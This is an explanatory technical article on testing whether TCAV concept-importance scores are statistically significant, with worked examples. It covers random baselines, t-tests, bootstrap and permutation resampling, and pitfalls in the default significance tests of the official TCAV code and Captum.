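# Testing whether concept-importance scores are statistically significant: resampled concept vectors, chance baselines and corrections for multiple comparisons

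## What a concept score measures and why it needs a test

A concept-importance score measures how strongly a neural network's prediction depends on something a person would recognise, such as stripes, the colour red or a type of lesion in the eye. Researchers use these scores to check whether a trained network relies on sensible evidence. An older family of methods, feature attribution, scores the importance of each pixel in one picture, and the user has to guess what the important pixels have in common. With a concept score, the user chooses the concept, and the score covers a whole class of pictures. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method of this kind, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), using the example of how strongly a network's "zebra" output depends on stripes.

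TCAV gives each concept a score between 0 and 1. It produces a score for any set of images, even images with nothing in common, so a high score for stripes may reflect how the network responds to stripes or may be due to chance.

### From images to a concept vector

A neural network processes an image in layers. Each layer turns a list of numbers into a new list, whose entries are called the layer's activations for that image. If a layer produces *m* numbers, each image becomes a point in a space of *m* dimensions. At the end, the network produces one number per class and predicts the class with the highest number. Usually no single activation stands for a concept such as stripes, so TCAV looks for a direction in the space instead.

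The analyst chooses a layer and gathers two sets of images. The concept set shows the concept, for example in 50 photographs of striped things, though Kim and colleagues sometimes needed only 30 pictures from a search engine. The random set holds randomly drawn images, usually from the network's training data. When an image passes through the network, the layer's activations form a list of numbers *a*, which can be treated as a point in space. A linear classifier then looks for the flat boundary that best separates the concept points from the random ones (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, a hyperplane in more). It looks for a vector *v* and a number *b* such that *a* · *v* + *b* is positive for concept images and negative for random ones, where *a* · *v* is the dot product, found by multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results. The vector *v*, called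 the concept activation vector (CAV), is perpendicular to the boundary and points to the concept's side. The separation need not be perfect, and *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) reports that these classifiers are usually 80 to 95 percent accurate.

Several classifiers can produce a CAV. The simplest subtracts the average random activations from the average concept activations, then divides the difference by its length. For example, if a layer has only two activations, and the striped images average (5, 4) and the random images (1, 1), the difference is (4, 3). Its length is 5, so the CAV is (0.8, 0.6). *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) compares this method with the more common classifiers.

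If a classifier separates the two groups well, the layer carries information about stripes, but the network may not use that information to recognise zebras. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate questions, using the classifier's accuracy to test whether the layer carries the information and the sensitivity score to test whether the network uses it.

### From the vector to a score

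Take one zebra image and move its activations a tiny step along the CAV. The rate at which the zebra output changes is the sensitivity score of that image:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's activations for image x, and h is the rest of the network, from that layer to the zebra output. The gradient ∇h has one entry per activation, giving the rate at which the output changes with that activation alone. Li explains in the textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts* that the score is positive when the gradient and the CAV form an angle of less than 90 degrees, and negative when the angle is greater. A positive score means that more "stripedness", as the CAV represents it, would raise the zebra output.

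The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this number is positive:

TCAV score = (number of class images with S(x) > 0) ÷ (number of class images)

With the CAV from above and five invented zebra images, the whole calculation fits in a small table.

| Zebra image | Gradient | Dot product with (0.8, 0.6) | Sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 | + |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | + |
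| 3 | (−1, 2) | −0.8 + 1.2 = 0.4 | + |
| 4 | (0.5, −1) | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | − |
| 5 | (3, 0) | 2.4 + 0 = 2.4 | + |

Four of the five signs are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. This means that for 80 percent of the zebra images, a small step towards stripes raises the zebra output. The score uses only the signs, so image 5, at 2.4, counts as much as image 2, at 0.2, and a score of 0.8 does not mean that stripes make up 80 percent of the evidence for a zebra. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that the sizes could be used too, but kept to signs because the result is easy to interpret. Schnoor and colleagues read a score near 1 as a mostly positive influence, near 0.5 as a neutral one and near 0 as a mostly negative one. They add that a sensitivity of exactly zero counts as "not positive". A low score can therefore also come from a concept that makes no difference.

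There is some evidence that the TCAV score tracks what a network relies on. Kim and colleagues made a set of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them, and trained four networks, each on a version with a different share of wrong captions. Then they tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that had relied on the captions would do badly. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the picture's TCAV score was high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and so did the picture's score. These results cover only two classes in a setting built for the purpose, so they don't guarantee that the score works in general.

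### Why random images also get a score

If the analyst replaces the striped photographs with 50 randomly drawn images and runs everything again, the classifier will still find a boundary. A layer often has thousands of activations, and when there are more dimensions than images, a hyperplane can split almost any collection of points into any two groups. The resulting direction depends on which images were drawn. It still forms some angle with each zebra gradient, so each zebra image gets a sign and the class gets a score. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, found in practice that even random vectors give nonzero sensitivity scores.

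The example of the five zebras shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the random images produce a CAV of (0.6, −0.8). The dot products are then 0.4, 1.4, −2.2, 1.1 and 1.8. Four of the five are positive, so the score is 0.8, the same as for stripes.

Chance also changes the score of a real concept. If a new random set rotates the striped CAV by about 16 degrees, from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8), image 2's value drops from 0.2 to −0.2 and the score falls from 0.8 to 0.6, even though the network and the stripes are the same. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that an analyst may get a score of 0.7 in one run (one fit of a CAV with one draw of examples) and 0.5 in the next, and so reach opposite conclusions about whether the concept matters.

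Kim and colleagues address this problem in the same paper by fitting the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against new random images. They accept the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5 in a t-test. In GoogLeNet, a widely used image classifier, the "dotted" concept got a high score for zebras at one layer but failed the test.

Checks of this sort are now common well beyond TCAV. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations of AI systems, lists the "significance check" as a separate metric and cites 15 works for it. In the web version of the entry, hosted by the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), 13 of these works concern feature attribution and two concern concepts. One of those two is the original TCAV paper. In each case, the researchers compare an explanation with a random or naive one and test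 whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

### Null hypothesis, p-value and power

The null hypothesis is that the concept has no more effect on the class than chance would produce. The analyst can estimate what chance produces by scoring many random concepts, which are sets of random images treated as concept sets. Their scores form the null distribution.

The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a score at least as far from the chance value as the one observed. With a chance value of 0.5, it comes down to counting, and Pfau and colleagues compute it in this way:

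p = share of null scores at least as far from 0.5 as the concept's score

Suppose stripes score 0.8 and the analyst scores 1,000 random concepts. If 120 of them score 0.8 or above, or 0.2 or below, the p-value is 0.12. Both ends count because a concept can count against a class as well as for it. Random concepts produce scores this extreme about one time in eight, so the score of 0.8 is weak evidence that stripes matter. If only 10 of the 1,000 are this extreme, the p-value is 0.01, and an analyst who had fixed a threshold of 0.05 in advance would reject the null hypothesis and call the result statistically significant. The p-value is the probability of a score at least this extreme if the concept is irrelevant, not the probability that the concept is irrelevant.

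A false positive is a significant result for a concept that has no real effect. At a threshold of 0.05, a test gives false positives in 5 percent of the cases where there is no effect, provided that the null distribution is right. The null distribution is hard to check on a real network because nobody knows for certain which concepts the network uses. Pfau and colleagues worked around this problem with negative controls, which are pairs of concept and class for which they expected no effect. They used textures for the great white shark and colours for the apron. They concede that their expectation could be wrong in a given case, but a test that finds an effect in every such pair has a problem.

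The opposite error is to miss a real effect. A test's power is the probability that it detects an effect that exists. Power depends on the size of the effect and on how widely the null scores spread. A concept that scores 0.7 stands out if nearly all random concepts score between 0.4 and 0.6, but not if they range from 0.1 to 0.9, even if the network does use the concept. Pfau and colleagues therefore advise analysts who can choose between several concept sets to take the one whose null scores vary least. A stricter threshold, such as the 0.01 that Nicolson and colleagues use, reduces false positives but also lowers power.

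### Where the chance value of 0.5 comes from

The average score is 0.5 because the two random sets are interchangeable. Suppose A and B are random sets of equal size, and a CAV is fitted to point from A towards B, with B as the concept. Treating A as the concept instead reverses the CAV and flips the sign of every sensitivity score, so a TCAV score of *s* becomes 1 − *s* (ignoring sensitivities of exactly zero). In the example, (0.6, −0.8) scores 0.8 and its reverse, (−0.6, 0.8), scores 0.2. Because the choice of concept set is arbitrary, scores of *s* and 1 − *s* are equally likely, and they average 0.5.

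*Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023), which presents a method for finding concepts automatically, takes 0.5 as the expected score for random image patches and interprets it as half the images of a class being pushed up and half down. That split can happen, but the symmetry does not require it, because it fixes only the average score over many random concepts and does not determine the score of any single one.

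The difference matters most near the end of a network. If everything after the chosen layer is linear, the gradient is the same for every image, so all the signs agree and the score can only be 0 or 1. Pfau and colleagues point this out for the linear case in general. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026), a study of networks that detect skin cancer, found this in the last layers of two of its three networks. Random concepts can still average 0.5 at such a layer, with about half scoring 1 and half scoring 0, so a single score of 1, the highest possible, does not distinguish a meaningful concept from a random one.

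One can also measure the chance value. Nicolson and colleagues fit CAVs to pairs of random sets, use the mean of the resulting scores as the baseline, and report that this mean is often very close to 0.5.

### Three procedures that go by the name of bootstrapping

All of these tests repeat the scoring with different data, and people often use "bootstrapping" for any such repetition, though it can mean three procedures that answer different questions. Kim and colleagues draw fresh random sets while keeping the concept set fixed, which shows how much the score depends on the choice of random images. This cannot show whether another 50 pictures of stripes would have given a different answer. For that, the analyst has to resample the concept examples. A bootstrap in the strict sense does so by drawing with replacement from the images at hand, so that some appear more than once and others not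 at all. *Best of both worlds* (2021) describes a procedure of this kind for comparing two models. It refits the CAVs on each resampled data set, recomputes the difference between the models' TCAV scores, and takes the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile as a 95 percent confidence interval. Pfau and colleagues shuffle the labels instead. They keep the images but randomly reassign which ones count as examples of the concept, which destroys any link between the images and the concept, and then recompute the score. Repeating this many times gives a null distribution, which is the distribution of scores a meaningless concept would get, and the test built on it is a permutation test. The other two procedures measure uncertainty in the concept's own score. The three are easy to confuse in a methods section. Wenkmann and Garreau draw their random sets with replacement from a large pool,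 which looks like a bootstrap, but their concept set never changes. The melanoma study replaces both the concept and random sets in each of its 20 runs, so its spread mixes the two sources of variation.

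## Running the standard test with repeated concept vectors

Kim and colleagues introduced the standard test, which repeats the scoring with the same concept set but a new random set in each run. Schnoor and colleagues, who propose an alternative, still described it as the state of the art in 2026. The rationale is that a meaningful concept should give similar scores from run to run. If the network responds to stripes, replacing one batch of random images with another should change the CAV's direction only slightly, and the scores should stay on the same side of the chance value.

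### The procedure step by step

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter for the zebra class at one layer of a network.

1. Choose the class, the layer, the concept set and the significance level before computing any score. The concept set stays the same in every run.
2. Draw *n* random sets, each about as large as the concept set. Leave out images that show the concept or belong to the class.
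3. Fit one CAV for each random set by separating the concept set from it. Record how accurate each classifier is on images held back from the fitting.
4. Compute a TCAV score for each CAV, always over the same zebra images. Record all *n* scores.
5. Put random concepts in the place of the concept set and repeat steps 3 and 4. Record this second list of scores as well.
6. Compare the two lists with a t-test. Record both means, both standard deviations, the number of runs on each side and the p-value.
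7. Reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is below the level chosen in step 1. If the concept's mean is above the random mean, the concept counts towards the class, and if it is below, the concept counts against it.

Kim and colleagues' original version leaves out step 5 and compares the first list with the fixed value 0.5.

For step 2, Wenkmann and Garreau describe the usual approach of dividing a pool of random images into sets that share no images. A pool of 500 gives ten sets of 50. This way, one odd image can affect only one run. Li recommends at least ten random sets, though how many are enough depends on how much the scores vary.

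The record should also include the classifier used in step 3, because different classifiers give different CAVs. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, the original TCAV code fits a linear support vector machine by default, which finds the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups. The official code also offers logistic regression.

The accuracy must be measured on held-back images because a classifier can often separate the images it was fitted on almost perfectly, even if both groups are random. On new images, a classifier for a random concept should be right about half the time, and one for stripes should do much better. If it doesn't, its CAV has little to do with stripes, whatever the TCAV score. Captum, an open-source library from Meta that includes TCAV, holds back a third of the images by default and returns the accuracy on them. With 50 concept images and 50 random ones, that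 is 33 images, and a classifier that guesses will get at least 20 right about one time in seven. A single accuracy of 60 percent is therefore weak evidence that the layer represents the concept, so the analyst should look at the accuracies from all the runs.

The individual scores matter because very different sets can have the same mean. Ten scores close to 0.5 can average the same as five scores of 0 and five of 1, but in the second case the direction of the effect depends entirely on which random images the analyst drew. Anyone who later applies a different test will also need the full list.

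### Testing the scores against 0.5

In Kim and colleagues' version, the null hypothesis is that this concept set would score 0.5 on average over all the random sets the analyst could have drawn. The one-sample t-test measures how far the observed mean is from that value:

t = (x̄ − 0.5) ÷ (s ÷ √n)

Here x̄ is the mean of the concept's scores, s is their standard deviation and n is the number of runs. The standard error, s ÷ √n, estimates how far the mean of n runs typically falls from the long-run mean. A t of 3 means the observed mean is three standard errors above 0.5. The p-value comes from a t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which resembles the normal distribution but has heavier tails to allow for the error in estimating the standard deviation from a limited number of runs. The test is two-sided, so a mean far below 0.5 counts as much as one far above it.

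Suppose ten runs for the striped concept have a mean score of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The standard error is 0.08 ÷ √10, or about 0.025. The mean is 0.30 above the chance score of 0.5, so t is 0.30 divided by the unrounded standard error, or about 11.9. With 9 degrees of freedom, the p-value is about one in a million.

The formula requires the runs to be independent and their mean to be normally distributed. With the 500 runs that Kim and colleagues typically use, the mean will be close to normal even if the individual scores are not, but with ten runs it may not be, especially if many scores are close to the upper limit of 1. The test also uses exactly 0.5 as the chance score, but a single set of random images, kept fixed through all the runs, can produce a mean score well away from 0.5.

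Kim and colleagues tighten the threshold with a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses and state that every CAV used for the results in their paper passed the test.

### Comparing the scores with those of random concepts

Later researchers, including Nicolson and colleagues, measure the chance value instead of assuming it. Li's version of the test compares the concept's scores with an equal number of scores from random concepts, under the null hypothesis that the two sets have the same mean.

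The two lists often differ in spread, since the concept runs share one concept set while the random runs may each use a different one. Welch's t-test allows for this:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) ÷ √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

The subscript 1 stands for the concept runs and 2 for the random-concept runs. The square root is the standard error of the difference between the two means, and each list contributes to it according to its own spread and number of runs. The degrees of freedom come from a second formula:

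df = (s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)² ÷ [(s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (s₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1)]

The result is at least the smaller of n₁ − 1 and n₂ − 1, and at most n₁ + n₂ − 2. It is near the lower limit when the shorter list accounts for nearly all the uncertainty.

Suppose the analyst adds ten random-concept runs to the ten striped runs above.

| | Runs | Mean score | Standard deviation | s²/n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
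| Striped | 10 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.00064 |
| Random concepts | 10 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.00225 |

The last column sums to 0.00289, and the square root of that sum, about 0.054, is the standard error of the difference. The means differ by 0.30, so t is about 5.6. The second formula gives 13.7 degrees of freedom, or about 14, and the p-value is about 0.00007. The difference for stripes is therefore statistically significant at both the 0.05 and 0.01 levels. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in means runs from 0.18 to 0.42.

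The value of t has fallen from 11.9 to 5.6, although the striped scores have not changed and the random mean is exactly 0.5. It fell because the two-sample test estimates the random mean from ten scattered scores, while the one-sample test treats 0.5 as a known number. Most of the uncertainty in the difference comes from that estimate.

The p-value of 0.00007 is for the difference between the two means. When the analyst counted null scores, the p-value was instead the share of random concepts that scored as far from 0.5 as stripes did. That share would be much larger here, because the scores of individual random concepts vary far more than their mean.

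Student's t-test, an older two-sample test, assumes that both lists have the same true variance and estimates it from the pooled data. With equal numbers of runs, it gives the same t of 5.6 but has 18 degrees of freedom, which lowers the p-value to about 0.00003. The difference hardly matters here, but it can matter a great deal when the numbers of runs differ. If the analyst made 50 striped runs and ten random ones, with the same means and standard deviations, Welch's t would be 6.2 and Student's 9.2. The striped runs, which are more numerous and vary less, would dominate the pooled variance, so Student's test would understate the uncertainty in the random mean.

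Both two-sample tests require independent runs and roughly normal means, but Welch's test doesn't require equal variances. Li advises checking for normality and equal variances, and using a non-parametric test, which doesn't assume a normal distribution, if the scores fail the check.

### What the official code and Captum do by default

The official TCAV code runs the test inside a plotting function, `plot_results()`. For each concept and layer, it passes the random scores and the concept scores to SciPy's `ttest_ind`. Plotly's *T-Test in Python/v3* describes `ttest_ind` as a test for two samples with equal variances, so the official code uses Student's test. Welch's test requires the setting `equal_var=False`. The default threshold is 0.05, with no correction for the number of concepts or layers, but the user can pass a stricter value.

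The user chooses the number of runs when setting up the TCAV calculation. The plotting function's setting `num_random_exp`, with a default of 100, only helps determine how many bars to draw. The example on the package's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, sets the number of runs to 2. If that leaves two scores on each side, Student's test has only 2 degrees of freedom, and t must exceed 4.3 to reach significance at 0.05. With the means and standard deviations of the striped example, two runs on each side would give a t of 2.5 and a p-value of 0.13. The PyPI example shows how to call the code, but an analyst who copies it unchanged will miss most real effects.

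An edge case in `plot_results()` can also produce a false positive. If every score in both lists is the same, say 1, the formula for t divides zero by zero and the p-value is undefined. The code labels a concept "not significant" only if its p-value is greater than 0.05. An undefined value fails that comparison, so the code treats the concept as significant even though its scores are identical to the random ones. This is most likely with few runs at a late layer, where scores tend to be exactly 0 or 1.

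Captum's source code shows that its TCAV calculation returns scores for whatever pairs of sets the user supplies, without a significance test. The test appears in the tutorials. The image tutorial, *Show cases Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset*, compares striped images with four random sets of 120 images each and computes scores over 50 zebra images in GoogLeNet. It then runs `ttest_ind` at a significance level of 0.05 without a correction and presents the result as a comparison between striped and random images.

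The two lists in that comparison come from the same four classifiers. When a classifier separates two sets, Captum stores its weights *w* as the CAV for one set and −*w* as the CAV for the other, so the two scores add up to 1 unless some sensitivities are exactly zero. In the tutorial's printed output for one layer, striped and random score 1.00 and 0.00 in one run, and 0.98 and 0.02 in another. The "random" scores are the striped scores subtracted from 1, so they contain no information about how random concepts score.

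A mean differs from 1 minus itself exactly when it differs from 0.5, so the tutorial tests the same hypothesis as Kim and colleagues. But it gets the p-value wrong because `ttest_ind` treats the *n* scores and their *n* mirror images as 2*n* independent observations. This multiplies the one-sample t by √2 and doubles the degrees of freedom. For ten runs with a one-sample t of 2.0, the correct p-value is 0.08. The tutorial's method would give a t of 2.8 with 18 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.01, so a concept that should fail at 0.05 would pass.

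The tutorial does include some of the runs needed for a real comparison, since it treats one random set as a concept and scores it against the three others. But it then tests those scores against their own mirror images too. A user can repair the test by passing `ttest_ind` the four striped scores and the three scores of the random concept, with `equal_var=False`. Using several random concepts would be better still, because those three scores all depend on the same 120 images.

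Captum's *TCAV NLP* applies the same code to a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The concept is positive adjectives, and the five comparison sets contain random lines of poetry. The scores come from three sentences, so each can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If all five runs score 1, both lists have a standard deviation of zero, t is infinite and the p-value is 0. This result is informative about those three sentences but is very weak evidence about positive reviews in general.

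| Version | Compares the concept's scores with | Test | Runs for the concept | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues | 0.5 | One-sample t-test | Typically 500 | Bonferroni, for two hypotheses |
| *def plot_results()* | Scores of random concepts | Student's t-test at 0.05 | Chosen by the user | None |
| Captum, images | 1 minus the same scores | Student's t-test at 0.05 | 4 | None |
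| Captum, text | 1 minus the same scores | Student's t-test at 0.05 | 5 | None |

Google's LIT, a visual tool for inspecting models, doesn't show the user these choices. In LIT's *Performing Global Model Analysis with TCAV*, a blue bar shows the concept's score and a black line marks the score of randomly chosen examples. The walkthrough tests a classifier of film-review sentences. A concept built from 28 sentences that mention acting, actors or actresses scores about 0.91 for positive sentiment. The run for sentences that mention music was not statistically significant, and the walkthrough concludes that music doesn't seem to affect the prediction. The test doesn't justify that conclusion, because it may have lacked the power to detect a real effect.

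### The zebra example

Li's chapter in Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* takes a worked example from the official TCAV repository. The example tests the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" for the zebra class, at layer mixed4c of a network that Li identifies as InceptionV3. It uses ten random sets and a significance level of 0.05. Each concept set and each random set contains 50 images. "Striped" and "zigzagged" pass the test and "dotted" fails.

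The chart marks "dotted" with a star where the other two concepts have bars. The official plotting function adds a star when the p-value is above 0.05 and replaces the concept's mean score with a bar of height 0.01. A reader who doesn't know this could take the tiny bar for a score near 0, which would mean that dots count strongly against zebras, but the real mean could be anywhere between 0 and 1. The function prints the true means, standard deviations and p-values as text, so the analyst should save that output along with the chart. It doesn't print the classifiers' accuracies or the score of each run, so the analyst has to save those separately.

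The example doesn't correct for multiple tests. Li recommends a correction in practice but omits it here because there are only a few random sets. However, the number of random sets affects how precisely the test estimates each mean, not whether a correction is needed. That depends on the number of hypotheses, which Li notes in the same chapter is the number of concepts, here three. Dividing the significance level by three would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. The chart shows only that the p-values for "striped" and "zigzagged" were below 0.05, so it isn't clear whether either would pass the lower threshold.

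## Choosing what to resample and how many runs to make

In the standard test, the analyst redraws only the random images, so even a tiny p-value is no evidence that the result would hold for another set of concept images. More runs don't help, since they all use the same concept images.

### Where the variation comes from

The score also depends on the class inputs, not just the random examples and the concept examples. The TCAV score is a proportion, so it has sampling error. If stripes have a positive effect on 80 percent of all zebra images and the analyst scores 50 of them, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50), or about 0.06. This error doesn't show up across repeated runs because they all score the same zebra images. The simplest remedy is to use more images. With 1,000, the standard error falls to about 0.01.

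Fitting the classifier is a fourth source of variation. Some classifiers start from random values or go through the examples in random order, so they can give different CAVs for the same images. Wenkmann and Garreau varied the starting values for a network trained on tabular data and found that this made almost no difference compared with the choice of random examples. A CAV computed as a difference of means does not have this randomness.

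The table shows which sources each resampling scheme captures.

| What the analyst changes between runs | Random examples | Concept examples | Class inputs | Classifier fitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The classifier's random seed | No | No | No | Yes |
| The random set | Yes | No | No | If the seed changes too |
| The concept set, by bootstrap | No | Yes | No | If the seed changes too |
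| The concept set, by bootstrap, and the random set | Yes | Yes | No | If the seed changes too |
| The concept set and class inputs, by bootstrap, and the random set | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the seed changes too |

For a difference-of-means CAV, it's possible to work out how much each set of images contributes. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, derived the covariance of the vector *v* before scaling it to length 1:

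Cov(v) = Σ_random ÷ n_random + Σ_concept ÷ n_concept

Each Σ is a covariance matrix, which records how widely the activations of one group of images vary and how they vary together, and each n is the number of images in that group. Suppose the two groups vary equally. With 50 images in each, half of the CAV's variance comes from the concept examples, so an analyst who redraws only the random sets sees only the other half. If the analyst uses 500 random images per run instead, the runs will agree much more closely, but they will show only 9 percent of the variance, because the other 91 percent then comes from the concept examples. In the paper on α-TCAV, Schnoor and colleagues note that with unlimited random images, only the concept term remains.

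The standard test therefore treats the concept set as exact. That is reasonable for a question about those 50 images, but analysts usually want to draw a conclusion about stripes in general.

Wenkmann and Garreau also varied the number of concept examples while leaving the random examples unchanged. Larger concept sets generally gave steadier CAVs and sensitivity scores, but the TCAV scores behaved less regularly. They warn that a large set can still represent the concept badly. They also cite a 2023 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who found that CAVs for the same concept can point in quite different directions when computed from different data sets.

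### Bootstrapping the concept examples

A bootstrap treats the images at hand as a stand-in for all the images the analyst might have collected. For a concept set of 50 images, it works as follows.

1. Compute the activations of all concept and random images, and the gradients of all class inputs. None of these depends on the CAV, so the analyst needs them only once.
2. Draw 50 images from the concept set with replacement. On average, about 32 different images turn up and about 18 don't.
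3. Draw a new random set from the pool.
4. Fit a CAV to the two samples. Measure its accuracy on the concept images that didn't turn up and on random images outside the sample.
5. Compute the TCAV score. To include the sampling error of the class, draw the class inputs with replacement too.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 about 1,000 times.
7. Sort the scores and report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as a 95 percent interval.

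With 1,000 repetitions, 25 scores lie beyond each end of the interval. *Best of both worlds* uses 100, which leaves only two or three scores beyond each end, so the ends would shift noticeably if the analyst repeated the procedure.

The images should be independent. A concept set with ten crops from each of five photographs has five independent examples, not 50, so the analyst should draw whole photographs in step 2. The same applies to several scans from one patient. Difference-of-means CAVs suit the procedure well because an image drawn twice counts twice in the average, and because they are quick to compute. Wenkmann and Garreau cite a measurement in which these CAVs were about 46 times faster than the usual classifiers.

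A bootstrap can't make up for images that are missing from the concept set. If all 50 striped images show fabric, every resample will show only fabric, and the interval won't account for striped animals.

### Getting a p-value from a bootstrap

Suppose the striped concept scores 0.80, and 1,000 bootstrap scores give an interval from 0.55 to 0.94. The bootstrap scores cluster around the estimate, and they measure how much the score might vary if the analyst had collected other examples of stripes. The share of them that reach 0.80 is not a p-value, because it will be roughly half whether the evidence is strong or weak. A p-value requires a null distribution, which has to cluster around the chance value.

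One common way to get a two-sided p-value is to double the fraction of bootstrap scores that reach or cross the chance value, here 0.5. If 8 of the 1,000 scores are 0.5 or lower, the p-value is 2 × 8 ÷ 1,000, or 0.016. The p-value is below 0.05 when the 95 percent interval excludes 0.5. Analysts often add 1 to both the count and the total, which gives 0.018 here and prevents a p-value of exactly zero.

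The other way is to shift the distribution down by 0.30, so that it centres on 0.5, and count the scores that are then at least 0.30 away from 0.5. This assumes that the spread of scores is the same everywhere on the scale, which is doubtful because scores can't exceed 1. Scores near 1 have little room to vary, so shifting their distribution to the middle tends to give a null distribution that is too narrow and a p-value that is too small.

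Both p-values are approximate. An analyst can check them by putting 100 random concepts through the same bootstrap and computing a 95 percent interval for each. About five of the 100 intervals should exclude 0.5. If 30 do, the intervals are too narrow.

At a late layer where every score is 0 or 1, an interval from 0 to 1 is correct but not very informative. It's better to report the share of resamples that score 1.

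*Best of both worlds* combines a bootstrap with a separate null distribution. For each of the 100 bootstrap samples, the researchers also fit ten CAVs to the same images with shuffled labels. They first compare accuracies, and accept a CAV only if fewer than 5 percent of the shuffled ones classify new images as well as it does. Then they compare the sensitivity scores from the bootstrap, which show how uncertain the estimate is, with those from the shuffled CAVs, which show what to expect by chance.

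### More random examples per run

The analyst has to choose how many random examples to use in each run, *N*, and how many runs to make, *s*. Wenkmann and Garreau studied both choices while keeping the concept set fixed.

Their main theorem covers CAVs from logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. As the number of random images *N* grows, the CAV converges to a limiting vector, and its deviations from that limit approach a normal distribution whose variance falls as 1/N. Ten times as many random images give a tenth of the variance, or about a third of the standard deviation. They prove similar results for support vector machines and difference-of-means CAVs. For the latter, the result follows directly from the covariance formula, since the concept term is constant and the random term has *N* in its denominator.

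The logistic-regression theorem requires that the random images lie on every side of the average concept image in the activation space and that extreme activations be rare. It also assumes that the CAV converges to some limit, so it gives the rate of convergence but doesn't prove that convergence happens.

The sensitivity score of an image is the dot product of the CAV with a gradient that doesn't change between runs, so its variance also falls as 1/N. The variance of the TCAV score, however, often falls at first and then levels off. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to borderline inputs, whose sensitivity is close to zero. Suppose an image has a true sensitivity of exactly zero. Its estimates in two runs might be 0.3 and −0.2 with few random images, and 0.003 and −0.002 with many. The second pair is a hundred times closer to zero, but the sign still changes between runs, and the TCAV score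 uses only the sign.

Borderline inputs also tend to change sign together, because they all depend on the same CAV. Suppose 20 of 100 zebra images are borderline, and 60 of the 80 stable ones are positive. If the 20 changed sign independently, their changes would mostly cancel out, and the score would stay near 0.70 with a standard deviation of about 0.02. If they all change together, the score is either 0.60 or 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.10.

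Only a sensitivity of exactly zero keeps changing sign however large *N* gets. An image with a small nonzero sensitivity will eventually settle on one sign, although the *N* it takes may be far larger than anyone would use. The levelling off therefore describes the practical range of *N* more than the limit as *N* grows indefinitely.

To test all this, Wenkmann and Garreau varied *N* from 10 to 300. At each value they fitted 50 CAVs, each with its own draw of random examples, measured how much the 50 varied, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. They used four kinds of data:

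- images, with the concepts striped, zigzagged and dotted in several image classifiers
- census tables, with the concepts male and female in a network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000
- film reviews, with positive, negative and neutral adjectives as concepts
- pairs of images and text, in the models CLIP and LLaVA-1.5

They conclude that the variance of the CAV falls roughly as 1/N in all four. They also fitted curves of the form a/N + b to many of the results, where b is the variance that would remain however large N became. The next table uses these curves to show how much of the variance at N = 10 remains at N = 300 for one layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier. A pure 1/N decline would leave 3 percent.

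| How the CAV is fitted | CAV variance left | TCAV-score variance left | Standard deviation of one TCAV score at N = 300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of means | 5% | 10% | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression | 14% | 28% | 0.04 |
| Linear support vector machine | 63% | 66% | 0.06 |

The difference-of-means CAV comes close to the theory, and its TCAV score keeps improving over most of the range. The support vector machine, the default in the original code, hardly benefits from 30 times as many random images, so "roughly 1/N" overstates its improvement, at least at this layer. The problem is more serious in the census data. With a support vector machine at one hidden layer, the fitted curves put the standard deviation of a single TCAV score at 0.24 for one concept and 0.32 for the other, even at N = 300, which makes a single run there almost worthless.

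In the census network, a stronger penalty on large weights made the CAVs vary less. The amount of variation also differed a good deal between layers and between ways of rescaling the activations. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore advise recalculating the numbers for each new network or layer.

A large *N* also makes the classifier's accuracy harder to interpret. With 50 concept images and 500 random ones, a classifier that labels every image "random" is right 91 percent of the time. When the groups are this unequal, the analyst should compute the accuracy for each group separately and average the two.

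### More runs

Averaging scores over several runs reduces variance even when increasing *N* does not. If one run's score has variance σ² and the runs are independent, the mean of *s* runs has variance σ²/s. This holds even when borderline inputs keep changing sign, because they change in different directions in different runs. Wenkmann and Garreau tested this by dividing 2,000 random images into more and more sets. The variance of the mean score fell as the number of sets rose, even though each set became smaller.

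Based on their fitted curve for logistic regression at the same ResNet-50 layer, a single run with all 2,000 images would have a standard deviation of about 0.037 (extrapolating beyond the 300 they tested). Splitting them into ten runs of 200 would reduce the standard deviation of the mean to 0.012, and 40 runs of 50 would reduce it to 0.007.

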